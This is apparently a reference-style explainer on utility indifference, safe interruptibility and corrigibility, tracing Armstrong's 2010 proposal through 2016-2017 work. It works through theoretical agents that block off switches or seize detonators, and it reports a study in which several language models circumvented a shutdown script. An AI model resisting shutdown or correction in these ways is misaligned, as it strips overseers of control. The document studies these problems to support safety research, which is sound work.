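# Utility indifference and safe interruptibility: from Armstrong's 2010 proposal to the 2016 theorems

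## Why an off switch is not enough

An off switch helps only if the agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, leaves the switch alone. Even an agent with an ordinary goal may have reason to interfere with it. Utility indifference and safe interruptibility are two methods from AI safety research for building agents that neither resist nor provoke human intervention. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), described utility indifference in 2010. In this method, a designer edits the agent's goal so that a chosen event, such as the agent's own destruction, does not affect what it does. Safe interruptibility dates from 2016, when Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind proved that an operator can repeatedly stop certain learning agents during training without teaching them to avoid or cause the stops.

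### The incentive to stay on

The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a speech Steve Omohundro gave at a conference in March 2008. His example is a robot that plays chess. Once the robot is off it plays no more games, so by its own measure any action that lets someone turn it off is a very bad one, and it will act to prevent that even if nobody programmed a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues 2017) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and adds that even a robot with no preference between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it from reaching its goal.

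In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible course of the world, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average. Expected utility is this average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Omohundro justifies describing agents this way with a theorem from economics, which states that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing back. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel.

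Suppose a warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes it moves in a day. It moves 100 if it runs until evening and 40 if a supervisor switches it off at midday, which happens with probability 0.2. If the robot ignores the switch, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. If it first spends time blocking the switch, at a cost of 3 boxes, it moves 97 for certain. It blocks the switch. In general, write U_on and U_off for the utility of running and of shutdown, p for the probability of shutdown and c for the cost of blocking it. Blocking pays whenever

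c < p × (U_on − U_off).

A designer can try to change any of these quantities. Guards and locks raise c, which may be enough against a weak agent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, doubted that this would work against a strong one. He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would then have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but he thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a vastly more intelligent system. Lowering p means using the switch less, which defeats its purpose. Utility indifference targets the remaining quantity, the difference between U_on and U_off. If that difference is zero, the agent gains nothing by blocking the switch, whatever the value of c.

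### How a learning agent comes to avoid interruption

The chess robot works out in advance what it would lose by being shut down. A learning agent can arrive at the same behaviour without this foresight. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how with a second version of the warehouse robot.

This robot learns by reinforcement. At each step it receives a reward, a number that it tries to accumulate. It gets 0.6 for staying inside to sort boxes and 1 for going out and bringing a box in. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward k steps away the weight γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a policy of always fetching boxes is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a policy of always sorting is worth 6.

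Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Orseau and Armstrong's model has two states, inside and outside, but treating each trip as a single step reduces it to one state and simplifies the arithmetic. The robot's Q-value for an action is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action in a given state. If the robot acts optimally afterwards, fetching has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and sorting once before returning to fetching has a Q-value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Fetching has the higher value, so the robot fetches, as its designers intended.

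If it rains on half of the trips, and each time a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, the robot gets no reward for those trips. The average reward for a trip is then 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot does best by sorting forever.

| Action | Q-value, no interruptions | Q-value, half of all trips interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a box from outside | 10 | 5.9 |
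| Sort boxes inside | 9.6 | 6 |

The ranking has reversed, although the designers still want boxes fetched. The robot has learned to stay where nobody presses its off switch. It has not touched the switch, and it needs no concept of one to learn this. If one of its actions had disabled the switch and led to more reward, the same learning process would have favoured that action too.

The robot does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them from experience. To do so, it must explore, which means sometimes trying an action other than the one with the highest current Q-value. A common method is to pick an action at random with some small probability. A robot that began with sorting and never tried the door would keep getting a reward of 0.6 per step and never learn that fetching yields more. Frequent interruptions can cut exploration short.

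### When shutdown pays

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. But if the reward is too large, U_off exceeds U_on, and the agent gains by making shutdown more likely.

The same reversal can happen without any added reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They defined death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and showed that for this agent, death is equivalent to a state that gives zero reward for ever. If its other rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, but if they are bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

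Subtracting 2 from both of the warehouse robot's rewards makes them −1 for fetching and −1.4 for sorting. Fetching for ever is then worth −10 and sorting for ever −14, so fetching is still the better job. But permanent shutdown is worth 0, so it moves from the worst option to the best. Adding a constant to every reward is normally harmless, and a programmer might do it without considering this effect. Martin and colleagues caution that their agents are too idealised for any computer to run and that real ones may behave differently. But the same arithmetic applies to any agent that compares a stream of future rewards with zero.

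In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a result about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026) restates the result in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Given six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what follows one. Most of the six are standard requirements, such as transitive preferences. The most important one here is that the agent attaches no value, good or bad, to tampering with the button as such. The conclusion would not hold for an agent with a strong enough aversion to tampering.

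### How far the argument reaches

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled critics who said he was anthropomorphising machines, or that his reasoning applied only to evolved systems. Neither objection affects the inequality above, which does not refer to feelings or evolution. He conceded that the argument fails for perverse goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

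Thorstad's objections are more serious. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, can count against self-preservation. Shutdown could hurt one goal without hurting the whole set, so the argument needs a premise about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. He also distinguishes resisting shutdown in general from resisting it in cases that would end in catastrophe. Arguments about existential risk require the second kind of resistance. But a catastrophe would set back many goals, and an agent that held them would have a reason to let people stop it.

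Thorstad reviews the most thorough experimental study he found, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how the model was to shut itself down. Thorstad concludes that one can learn little about catastrophe from a single harmless task on which one model accounted for most of the stubborn resistance. That seems right, but the case for indifference methods requires only that an agent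 told to finish a task will sometimes treat shutdown as an obstacle, which the study does show.

### People and dates

Armstrong's 2010 paper, a five-page FHI report, proposed changing an agent's utility function so that the agent values the two outcomes of a chosen event equally. Two workshop papers extended the idea in 2015. Armstrong's "Motivated Value Selection" adapted it to agents whose values change over time and which might otherwise manipulate how they change. Orseau and Armstrong credit his work of that year with the compensatory reward, an extra reward that cancels what an agent would gain or lose by a change of goal. The other paper, by Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong, was "Corrigibility", the term for an agent's cooperation with attempts to correct it or shut it down. It used the 2010 idea to make a large class of agents indifferent to future changes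 in their utility functions.

The 2016 paper, *Safely interruptible agents*, shifted the focus from an agent's goals to its actions. According to Oxford's publication record, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) accepted it on 6 May 2016 and met from 25 to 29 June. Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, wrote it with Armstrong, who gave two affiliations. One was FHI, a university institute, and the other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent institute in Berkeley, California, where he was a research associate according to MIRI.

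The follow-up paper *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sorts the existing techniques by purpose. Some make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. Others make the agent behave as if an event could never happen, or switch it from one goal to another as though it had not expected the change.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement, which lists the 2016 paper among its key publications.

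### "Google's big red button"

The 2016 paper's abstract describes an operator who presses "the big red button", and the press picked up the phrase. Newsweek credited Google DeepMind researchers with proposing the idea of an off switch. Myers (2016) said much the same on the World Economic Forum's website, in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, and ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* presented the work as a way of "stopping robots from ruling humanity". The better accounts were mixed. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* correctly reported that the aim was to keep agents from learning to prevent interruptions, but its headline was about a button, and it said the paper had "several" authors besides the two who wrote it.

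Orseau and Armstrong assume that a signal can reach the agent and override its actions, and they study what the agent learns from being interrupted. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called the newspaper description of this work misleading because installing a kill switch is not a technical challenge, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid it is. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement gives the example of a Mars rover being trained on Earth. Whenever it strays out of bounds, engineers shut it down and carry it back to the start. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to count on it.

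### The choices a designer faces

A designer who wants an agent to leave its off switch alone must first decide what to change. If the agent has an explicit utility function, the designer can alter it so that the agent ignores the event that triggers shutdown. If people expect to replace the agent's goal later, the agent needs compensation when it changes. The designer can instead leave the goal as it is and override the agent's actions.

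Overriding an agent's actions makes the choice of learning rule important, because Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of updating Q-values, react differently to interruptions. The designer needs to know which feature of the rule causes the difference before applying the result to other algorithms. The designer also has to set the interruption rate, which is the upper bound on the probability that a pressed button takes effect at a given step. The rate should start low, because frequent early interruptions may keep the agent from exploring enough to learn its task, and then rise so that the operator can rely on the button. Finally, the designer has to check what harm the agent could still do while meeting the definition of safe interruptibility, and whether the proof's assumptions hold for the actual system, which today is likely to be an agent built on a language model.

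## Editing a utility function so that an agent ignores an event

The most direct way to make an AI indifferent to its own destruction would be to set the utility of destruction by hand. For the detonator scenario in his 2010 report, Armstrong considered giving destruction the same utility as a successful revolt against humanity. But to make the two equal, a designer would have to know the utility the AI assigns to a revolt, and could then simply lower it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method for cases where the utility function is too complicated for people to understand and nobody can define a revolt exactly.

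An indifferent AI might still revolt, but the hope is that it would do so without disabling the detonator, because a simpler plan has less that can go wrong. When Armstrong posted the idea online for discussion in 2010, he gave the example of an AI whose revolt fails 1% of the time if it ignores the person at the detonator and 2% of the time if it also has to control them. If the explosives work 99% of the time, an ordinary AI has about a 1% chance of taking over if it ignores the person and a 98% chance if it controls them. An indifferent AI counts destruction as much as success, so for it the figures are 99% and 98%. It therefore ignores the person, who can then blow it up.

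### The construction

In this set-up, pressing the detonator triggers a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that determines whether the explosives go off. They explode if X = 1, which has probability p, and nothing happens if X = 0, which has probability 1 − p. The designer makes p very high.

Call a complete course of history a "world", and let u be the agent's original utility function. Worlds in which X never takes place keep their old utility. Armstrong sorts the rest into classes, putting two worlds in the same class E if they share the same history up to X. Worlds in one class differ only in how X turns out and in what comes afterwards. Write E1 for the worlds in the class where X = 1, E0 for those where X = 0, and U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility of each group, with each world weighted by its probability. The edited utility function v is

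v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) for worlds in E1,

v = u for all other worlds.

Subtracting U(E1) removes the expected utility of destruction after that history, and adding U(E0) replaces it with the expected utility of survival after the same history. Every world in E1 shifts by the same amount, so an aftermath of the explosion that was 3 points better than another under u is still 3 points better under v.

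In an earlier draft, Armstrong planned a single correction for all worlds with X = 1. He sorted the worlds by history after the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could undo that correction. The table shows this problem with four equally likely worlds and two possible histories, A and B.

| World | u | v with one correction for all | v with a correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|
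| History A, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| History B, X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History A, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| History B, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The worlds with X = 0 are worth 1 on average and those with X = 1 are worth 0, so the single correction adds 1 to both worlds with X = 1. The two outcomes then have equal expected value as long as the agent does not know which history it is in. If it learns that it is in A, X = 0 is worth 2 and X = 1 only 1, so it has a reason to interfere. With a separate correction for each history, both outcomes are worth 2 after A and 0 after B.

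A designer could instead recalculate the single correction whenever the agent learns something. Armstrong rejected this because the agent's utility function would keep changing in predictable ways. Others could exploit such an agent. The agent might also avoid information that would change its goals for the worse, or remove the mechanism when it improved itself.

### Why the probability drops out

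The proof is short. All worlds in E1 receive the same correction, so their average under v is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which equals U(E0). The worlds in E0 keep their old utilities, so their average is also U(E0). The expected value of the whole class is therefore

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0),

whatever p is.

The proof must also cover what the agent learns before X. Worlds in the same class are identical until X, so any observation the agent makes before then is either compatible with all of them or rules them all out. No observation can therefore remove part of E1 and leave E0 untouched. The balance holds at every moment up to X, and Armstrong concludes that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X for every value of p.

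For example, suppose X is certain to happen and X = 1 has probability 0.99. An agent that leaves the explosives alone gets a utility of 0 if they go off and 100 if they do not. Disarming them beforehand takes 5 off the 100, so the agent gets 95 either way.

| Choice | Utility if X = 1 | Utility if X = 0 | Expected utility before the edit | Expected utility after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the explosives alone | 0 | 100 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100 |
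| Disarm them | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Before the edit, the agent disarms the explosives. By the inequality for blocking an off switch, it would do so whenever p × 100 is greater than the 5 units of value it loses by disarming them, or p > 0.05. The edit raises the value of leaving the explosives alone and having them go off from 0 to 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. The value of disarming them stays at 95 − 95 + 95 = 95. The agent now leaves the explosives alone, and it would do the same if disarming them reduced the value by only 1 and an explosion were even more likely.

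The original agent would also have calculated 100 if it had been sure that X = 1 would never happen. This holds in general, because the value of every class under v is the value of its X = 0 half under u. The edited agent plans as if the explosives were duds, but its beliefs are still accurate. If asked, it could truthfully put the chance of an explosion at 99%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later named this effect "effective disbelief" and explained it with a coin toss. A person who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. A person who thinks the coin is fair, but whose reward is fixed if it lands heads, will do the same, because the bet affects their reward only if the coin lands tails. The comparison holds only for events whose probability the agent cannot change, which they call "unriggable".

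Bribes that depend on X also leave the agent indifferent. If someone promises the agent 10 extra points for surviving, U(E0) rises by 10, and the correction adds 10 points to the worlds in which the agent does not survive. If someone promises 10 points for X = 1, U(E1) rises by 10, and the correction subtracts 10 points from those worlds.

### What the designer has to supply

The formula uses the same two averages whatever u rewards, whether that is curing diseases or making paperclips. The designer needs to be able to access and change u, but does not need to know which worlds u ranks highly or why. This is an advantage over choosing the utility of destruction by hand.

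Someone still has to sort the worlds into classes, and Armstrong thought people were unlikely to manage it. The AI would be much better at it, but he warned that letting it do the sorting could be dangerous, especially while it is improving itself and its picture of the world. He was somewhat reassured that the correction is simple. A programmer could attach it to the utility function as a separate piece of code and, he hoped, check it.

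The designer must also choose a suitable event. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss or an event that is uncertain only because the agent lacks information. He wanted p to stay constant and to avoid the risk of dividing by zero. The average U(E0) is the probability-weighted total utility of the worlds in E0 divided by their total probability. If the agent worked out in advance that X would be 1, both totals would be zero, the correction would be undefined, and the program's behavior would depend on its implementation. A quantum measurement, or perhaps a coin toss in a chaotic environment, keeps both outcomes possible until the last moment. For the same reason, the explosives must have a small chance of failing, because the value that the agent assigns to destruction comes from the case where they fail.

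An agent that is still learning about the world may not be able to tell all the relevant histories apart. Armstrong's refinement lemma shows that it can start with coarse categories and divide them later. Suppose two histories are equally likely, survival is worth 120 after the first and 80 after the second, and destruction is worth 0 after both. An agent that cannot yet distinguish the histories values destruction at 100, the average value of survival. Once it can distinguish them, it values destruction at 120 after the first and 80 after the second. The average is still 100, so its earlier calculations for the combined category remain correct.

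The lemma requires X to be independent of everything that happened before it. If X = 1 had probability 0.9 after the better history and 0.5 after the worse one, the better history would make up a larger share of the worlds with X = 1 than of those with X = 0. Even with the right correction for each history, the combined averages would be about 106 for X = 1 and 87 for X = 0. (Armstrong's printed proofs twice have p − 1 where they need 1 − p, but the results are unaffected.)

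The lemma also gives people a way to monitor the agent. If they have a rougher version of its utility function that they can understand, they can check that the two halves of any category they can recognise have the same average utility.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI that can redesign itself may replace its utility function. Armstrong treats the correction as a filter F that turns u into v. Applying F again changes nothing, because the two halves of every class are already equal. Any utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to X, so the question is whether an AI that starts with such a function will only ever replace it with another of the same kind.

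Armstrong wrote that it "feels evident" that the agent would keep the filter, as long as nothing makes the filter itself a disadvantage. The worked example supports him. A successor with the original utility function would disarm the explosives, an outcome the edited agent values at 95. A successor with the edited function would leave them alone, which the edited agent values at 100, so the edited agent has a reason to keep the filter. That reason can be outweighed, as in Armstrong's example of another agent that swears to blow up any AI with a filtered utility function.

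Armstrong also saw that an AI could keep the filter but defeat its purpose by redesigning its utility function. The filter affects only worlds in which X happens, so the new function could pass every check on those worlds while giving a higher value to revolt in all the worlds where nobody presses the detonator. He therefore recommended keeping the code for F in one place, making it easy to verify, and taking great care with any self-improving AI.

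### Objections in the online discussion

Several readers thought the method assumed away the hard part. One argued that a filter is unnecessary if you know the utility function and impossible to apply if you don't. Armstrong replied that people can know a utility function without being able to foresee what an agent will do with it. This answers the objection for an agent with an explicit utility function, but not for one whose goals are spread through its code, which was another reader's worry. A later commenter made a similar point about chess programs, which choose moves by rules of thumb such as counting pieces and never calculate the expected value of winning. Armstrong suggested editing the final goal and letting the program work out new rules of thumb from it, which still requires a final goal that someone can find and edit.

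Another reader proposed editing the agent's beliefs instead. The designer would set the probability of every world with X = 1 to zero and scale up the probabilities of the worlds with X = 0. In the worked example, this agent would also value leaving the explosives alone at 100 and disarming them at 95. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same but preferred to edit utilities. A highly intelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and conclude that this made it less effective. It would still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might try to repair its beliefs. And if it survived X = 1, it would have to make sense of an event it had considered impossible.

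Survival matters because Armstrong also had uses other than explosives in mind. One was an AI that only answers questions, which people worry might choose its answers to manipulate its readers. He suggested sending each answer through a device with a tiny chance of erasing it, and editing the AI's utility function so that worlds where someone reads the answer have the same average value as worlds where the device erases it. The AI would then choose its answers as if nobody would read them. The theorem allows this because it holds whichever outcome is more likely.

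The reader who had proposed editing beliefs also doubted that ignoring the explosives would change much. People have other ways to stop an AI, such as cutting the power, and the filter does not cover them. An AI planning a revolt would still avoid alarming anyone and appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small, but suggested that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people time to use the explosives.

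The edit also removes a deterrent, since an ordinary agent may behave well to avoid the explosion, but an indifferent one has no such reason. Armstrong accepted this and proposed a second set of explosives, as separate from the first as possible, to which the agent would not be indifferent. He also responded to the question of whether an indifferent agent might blow itself up because that is easier than most tasks. He replied that the edit gives destruction the value of survival, rather than giving survival the value of destruction, so the agent sees nothing to gain from setting off what it treats as a dud. It would do so only for some outside reason, such as an offer of money to press the button.

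A more practical difficulty is that an agent that ignores its own destruction does not prepare for it. Readers mentioned an AI that is flying aircraft or running a nuclear plant when the explosives go off. Suppose the agent in the worked example could give up 5 points to leave its work in a safe state, which would raise the value of the world after an explosion from 0 to 60. These precautions increase expected utility from 1 to about 60 under u but reduce it from 100 to 95 under v, so an agent that maximizes v does not take them. Armstrong agreed that such an AI should not directly control an unstable reactor, because the button would become too dangerous to press.

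### The lottery argument

The most probing objection came from a commenter who described a lottery. A ticket has a 1% chance of winning 99 and otherwise loses 1, so its expected value is zero. Suppose an agent buys a ticket and arranges to die if it loses. It survives only if it wins. If death is worth as much as survival, the agent should then value death at 99 too, which makes the gamble look very good. In a stronger version, the agent builds a helper that plays the lottery and tries to kill the agent after a loss. The agent
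blocks its own senses so that it cannot tell whether the ticket has won or lost.

Armstrong replied that the helper cannot make X come out as 1. It can only press the detonator, after which X comes out as 1 or 0 by chance, and the ticket has already lost either way. The filter therefore gives death after a losing ticket the same value as survival after a losing ticket, which is −1, so the plan is still worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0. Closing its eyes does not help the agent, because the classes in the final report depend on what happened, not on what the agent saw. The commenter accepted this answer.

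The reply fails if the agent can arrange the chosen event. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used a similar correction for an agent that switches goals when someone presses a shutdown button, with the press itself as the event. They proved that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it believed that nobody would. They also found that the agent could gain, by its own measure, from a device that pressed the button whenever the agent received bad news, which is another form of the lottery trick.

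## Compensating an agent when its goal is changed

Developers will often want to correct an agent's goal and keep the agent running. They need it to pursue the old goal until they step in and the new one afterwards, without trying to prevent, hasten or steer the change. Two papers from 2015 and one from 2017 propose doing this with compensation, an adjustment to the agent's utility that cancels what it would gain or lose from the change.

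### Why an agent might avoid learning its goal

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) starts from agents that learn their goals from people. Such an agent already has some values while it learns others, and the values it has can influence which questions it asks, whom it asks and when. In his example, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks two theories of value are equally likely. One gives a point for each cake and nothing for deaths, and the other gives a point for each death and nothing for cakes. Before it acts, the agent can ask its programmers which theory is right.

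Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and it can bake one cake or kill three people. It can ask its programmers which to value before it acts. If it does not ask, it kills, because killing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to be told "cake" and bake or to be told "death" and kill. A badly designed agent judges both futures by its current values, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and it does not ask. A designer can fix this by making the agent judge each future act by the values it will have at the time, which raises the value of asking to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But the problem returns if the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

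Armstrong's solution in principle was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's actions must not change, on average, the probability it gives to any theory of value, even conditional on any other fact. Under this rule, an agent that could predict the answer "cake" would already value cake. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and suspected that the rule might be too strict to use, so he turned to a cruder method based on his 2010 formula.

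Suppose the agent maximises u and its programmers send a signal telling it to maximise v. As in the 2010 design, a chance device almost always lets the signal through, and if it blocks the signal, it does so for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility function changes from u to

v − E(v | the goal changes) + E(u | the goal stays),

where E stands for the expected value in the case named after the bar. Take an agent that values deaths and expects to score 3, and whose programmers want it to value cakes, of which it can bake one. The payment is 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that accepts the change and bakes the cake ends up with 1 + 2 = 3, the same as if the device had blocked the signal, so it has no reason to avoid the message. It still bakes the cake, because the payment is already fixed and the cake adds a point.

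Armstrong proved that this agent pursues only u before the change and only v after it. By one of his lemmas, an agent that can make 10 paperclips today or 12 next week will wait, even if it knows that its programmers will give it a different goal tomorrow. By next week it no longer wants paperclips, so it makes none. The compensation covers only changes that arrive through the approved signal, so the agent keeps its ordinary reasons to resist anyone else who tries to alter its goal. Armstrong considered this an advantage.

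### A button between two actions

Soares and colleagues studied the same problem in a smaller model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes the result and acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at describing what they want and may contain mistakes. The shutdown one, U_S, is highest when the agent shuts down properly. The task is to combine them into a single function that leads the agent to shut down if someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause a press, to build only things that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue the normal goal.

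The simplest combination uses the normal utility function U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and the shutdown utility function U_S if somebody does. Suppose the normal task is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can give up 1 point of normal utility to move that chance to 10% or 90%. Whether it does so, and in which direction, depends on the utility the programmers assigned to a proper shutdown.

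| Value of a proper shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If a button press is worth 4 to the agent, which is less than no press is worth, the agent guards the button. If a press is worth 20, which is more, it tries to get someone to press it. An agent that can't reach the button itself might then do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. The agent leaves the button alone only when a press and no press are worth about the same to it.

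Setting the shutdown value to 10 by hand keeps the agent indifferent only while the normal task is also worth 10. If a setback reduces the task's value to 3, the agent gains 7 when the shutdown button is pressed. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a post that reprints material by researchers at MIRI, makes this point about any one-off scaling of the two utility functions.

Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for interfering with the button, which may look simpler, because an agent that still gains by deceiving its programmers will search for ways to influence them that their definition of deception does not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster design that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

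Their alternative is a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a).

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The value of f can be calculated even though the definition looks circular because the second term depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility function, which contains f. By the time of the second action f is a fixed number, so after a press the agent chooses whatever is best under U_S. An agent that acts many times needs a separate correction for every partial history.

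The correction meets the first requirement, and the agent will not give up any utility to change the probability that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues showed that the correction does not fully meet the other requirements.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke identify three aims of indifference methods: event-dependent rewards, effective disbelief, and seamless transition from one reward function to another. They illustrate all three with a robot at a concert venue that sells alcohol.

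The robot first works at the door. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two-thirds of the time. The robot can give a guest an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. It loses 1 point for asking. If it does not ask, a human has a 1% chance of checking the guest's ID afterwards. If the robot was wrong, the human corrects the mistake and the robot loses 1 point. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to a guest without one.

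If only the door counted, the robot would give wristbands to guests who look like adults. It would be wrong about a third of them and a third of those it refused. A human checks 1 guest in 100, so the robot would lose an average of 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 of a point per guest. Half of the guests would end up with a wristband and later buy a drink, so if the bar also counted, the robot would earn −1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300 of a point per guest. If it gave everyone a wristband, it would lose a point only when the guest was a minor and a human checked, which has probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. All the other guests would buy a drink, so it would earn 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. Because this is the higher score, a robot that looks ahead to the bar gives wristbands to everyone, including minors.

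A designer can prevent this by treating the move from door to bar as a change of reward function, from R to R′, and adding a compensatory reward right after it:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′).

Here V\*(R) is the highest total the robot could expect under the old reward function, and V(R′) is the total it expects under the new one, given how it will actually behave. Both are calculated from what has happened up to the change. While the robot is at the door, it expects to end up with V(R′) + C. The two V(R′) terms cancel and leave V\*(R), so its choices at the door can improve only its expected total under the old reward function. Once the robot is at the bar, C is fixed and no longer affects which action is best, so the robot maximises R′.

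The table shows the cancellation for each kind of guest. The last column, which adds the bar reward and the compensation, always equals the door reward.

| Guest after the door | Door reward | Bar reward | Compensation | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a wristband, robot not penalised | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Has no wristband, robot not penalised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor who lost a wristband in a check | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
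| Adult who gained a wristband in a check | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With compensation, judging by appearance is worth −1/300 and giving everyone a wristband is worth −1/200, so the robot chooses the honest policy of judging by appearance. It still serves drinks to everyone who has a wristband.

The honest policy wins by only 1/600 of a point per guest, though. The dishonest policy earns 0.495 points more at the bar, so the compensation has to take back at least 99.7% of the bar earnings or the robot will return to giving everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designer must calculate these quantities with the agent's own model of the world, even where it is wrong. A compensation formula that undervalued the robot's expected bar sales by half a percent would bring the bad behaviour back.

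They also point out that the robot expects the same reward with or without the compensation C, so it has no reason to preserve it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, (1 − ε) × V(R′) for some small ε, which gives the robot a small incentive to keep C. For the wristband robot, ε would have to be below about 0.0034, because the compensation must take back at least about 99.7% of the earnings.

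### Tying the reward to something the agent cannot influence

The other two aims don't require compensating the robot. It misbehaves because its bar reward depends on the wristband, which it controls. A designer can make the reward depend on something else.

One option, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a policy counterfactual, is to ask whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The answer is yes for adults and no for minors, and nothing the robot does at the door can change a guest's age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks to guests it believes to be adults. But this requires a suitable default policy, and it takes away people's control because the real wristband matters to the robot only as evidence of age. Staff could not use wristbands to tell the robot whom to serve, and people could not rely on an off switch treated the same way to stop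 it.

With a causal counterfactual, the robot earns a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, but only if a human has checked the guest's ID. The robot influences neither the check nor the guest's age, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands at the door. At the bar, the real wristband is still informative. A human who checked a minor would have removed the wristband, so a guest who has one may be a checked adult but cannot be a checked minor, and serving them is worthwhile. But the incentive is weak. If a guest looked like an adult and received a wristband without a penalty, serving them is worth only 2/299 of a point, because the robot knows that a human probably never checked their ID. Even a small competing motive could outweigh that.

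Effective disbelief works in a similar way. If the robot's whole reward counts only when a human checks the guest's ID, the robot behaves as if a human will check everyone. It then expects extra wristbands to bring penalties and no extra sales, because the human would take the wristbands away. This works only if the robot cannot influence who gets checked.

### Successors that ignore the button

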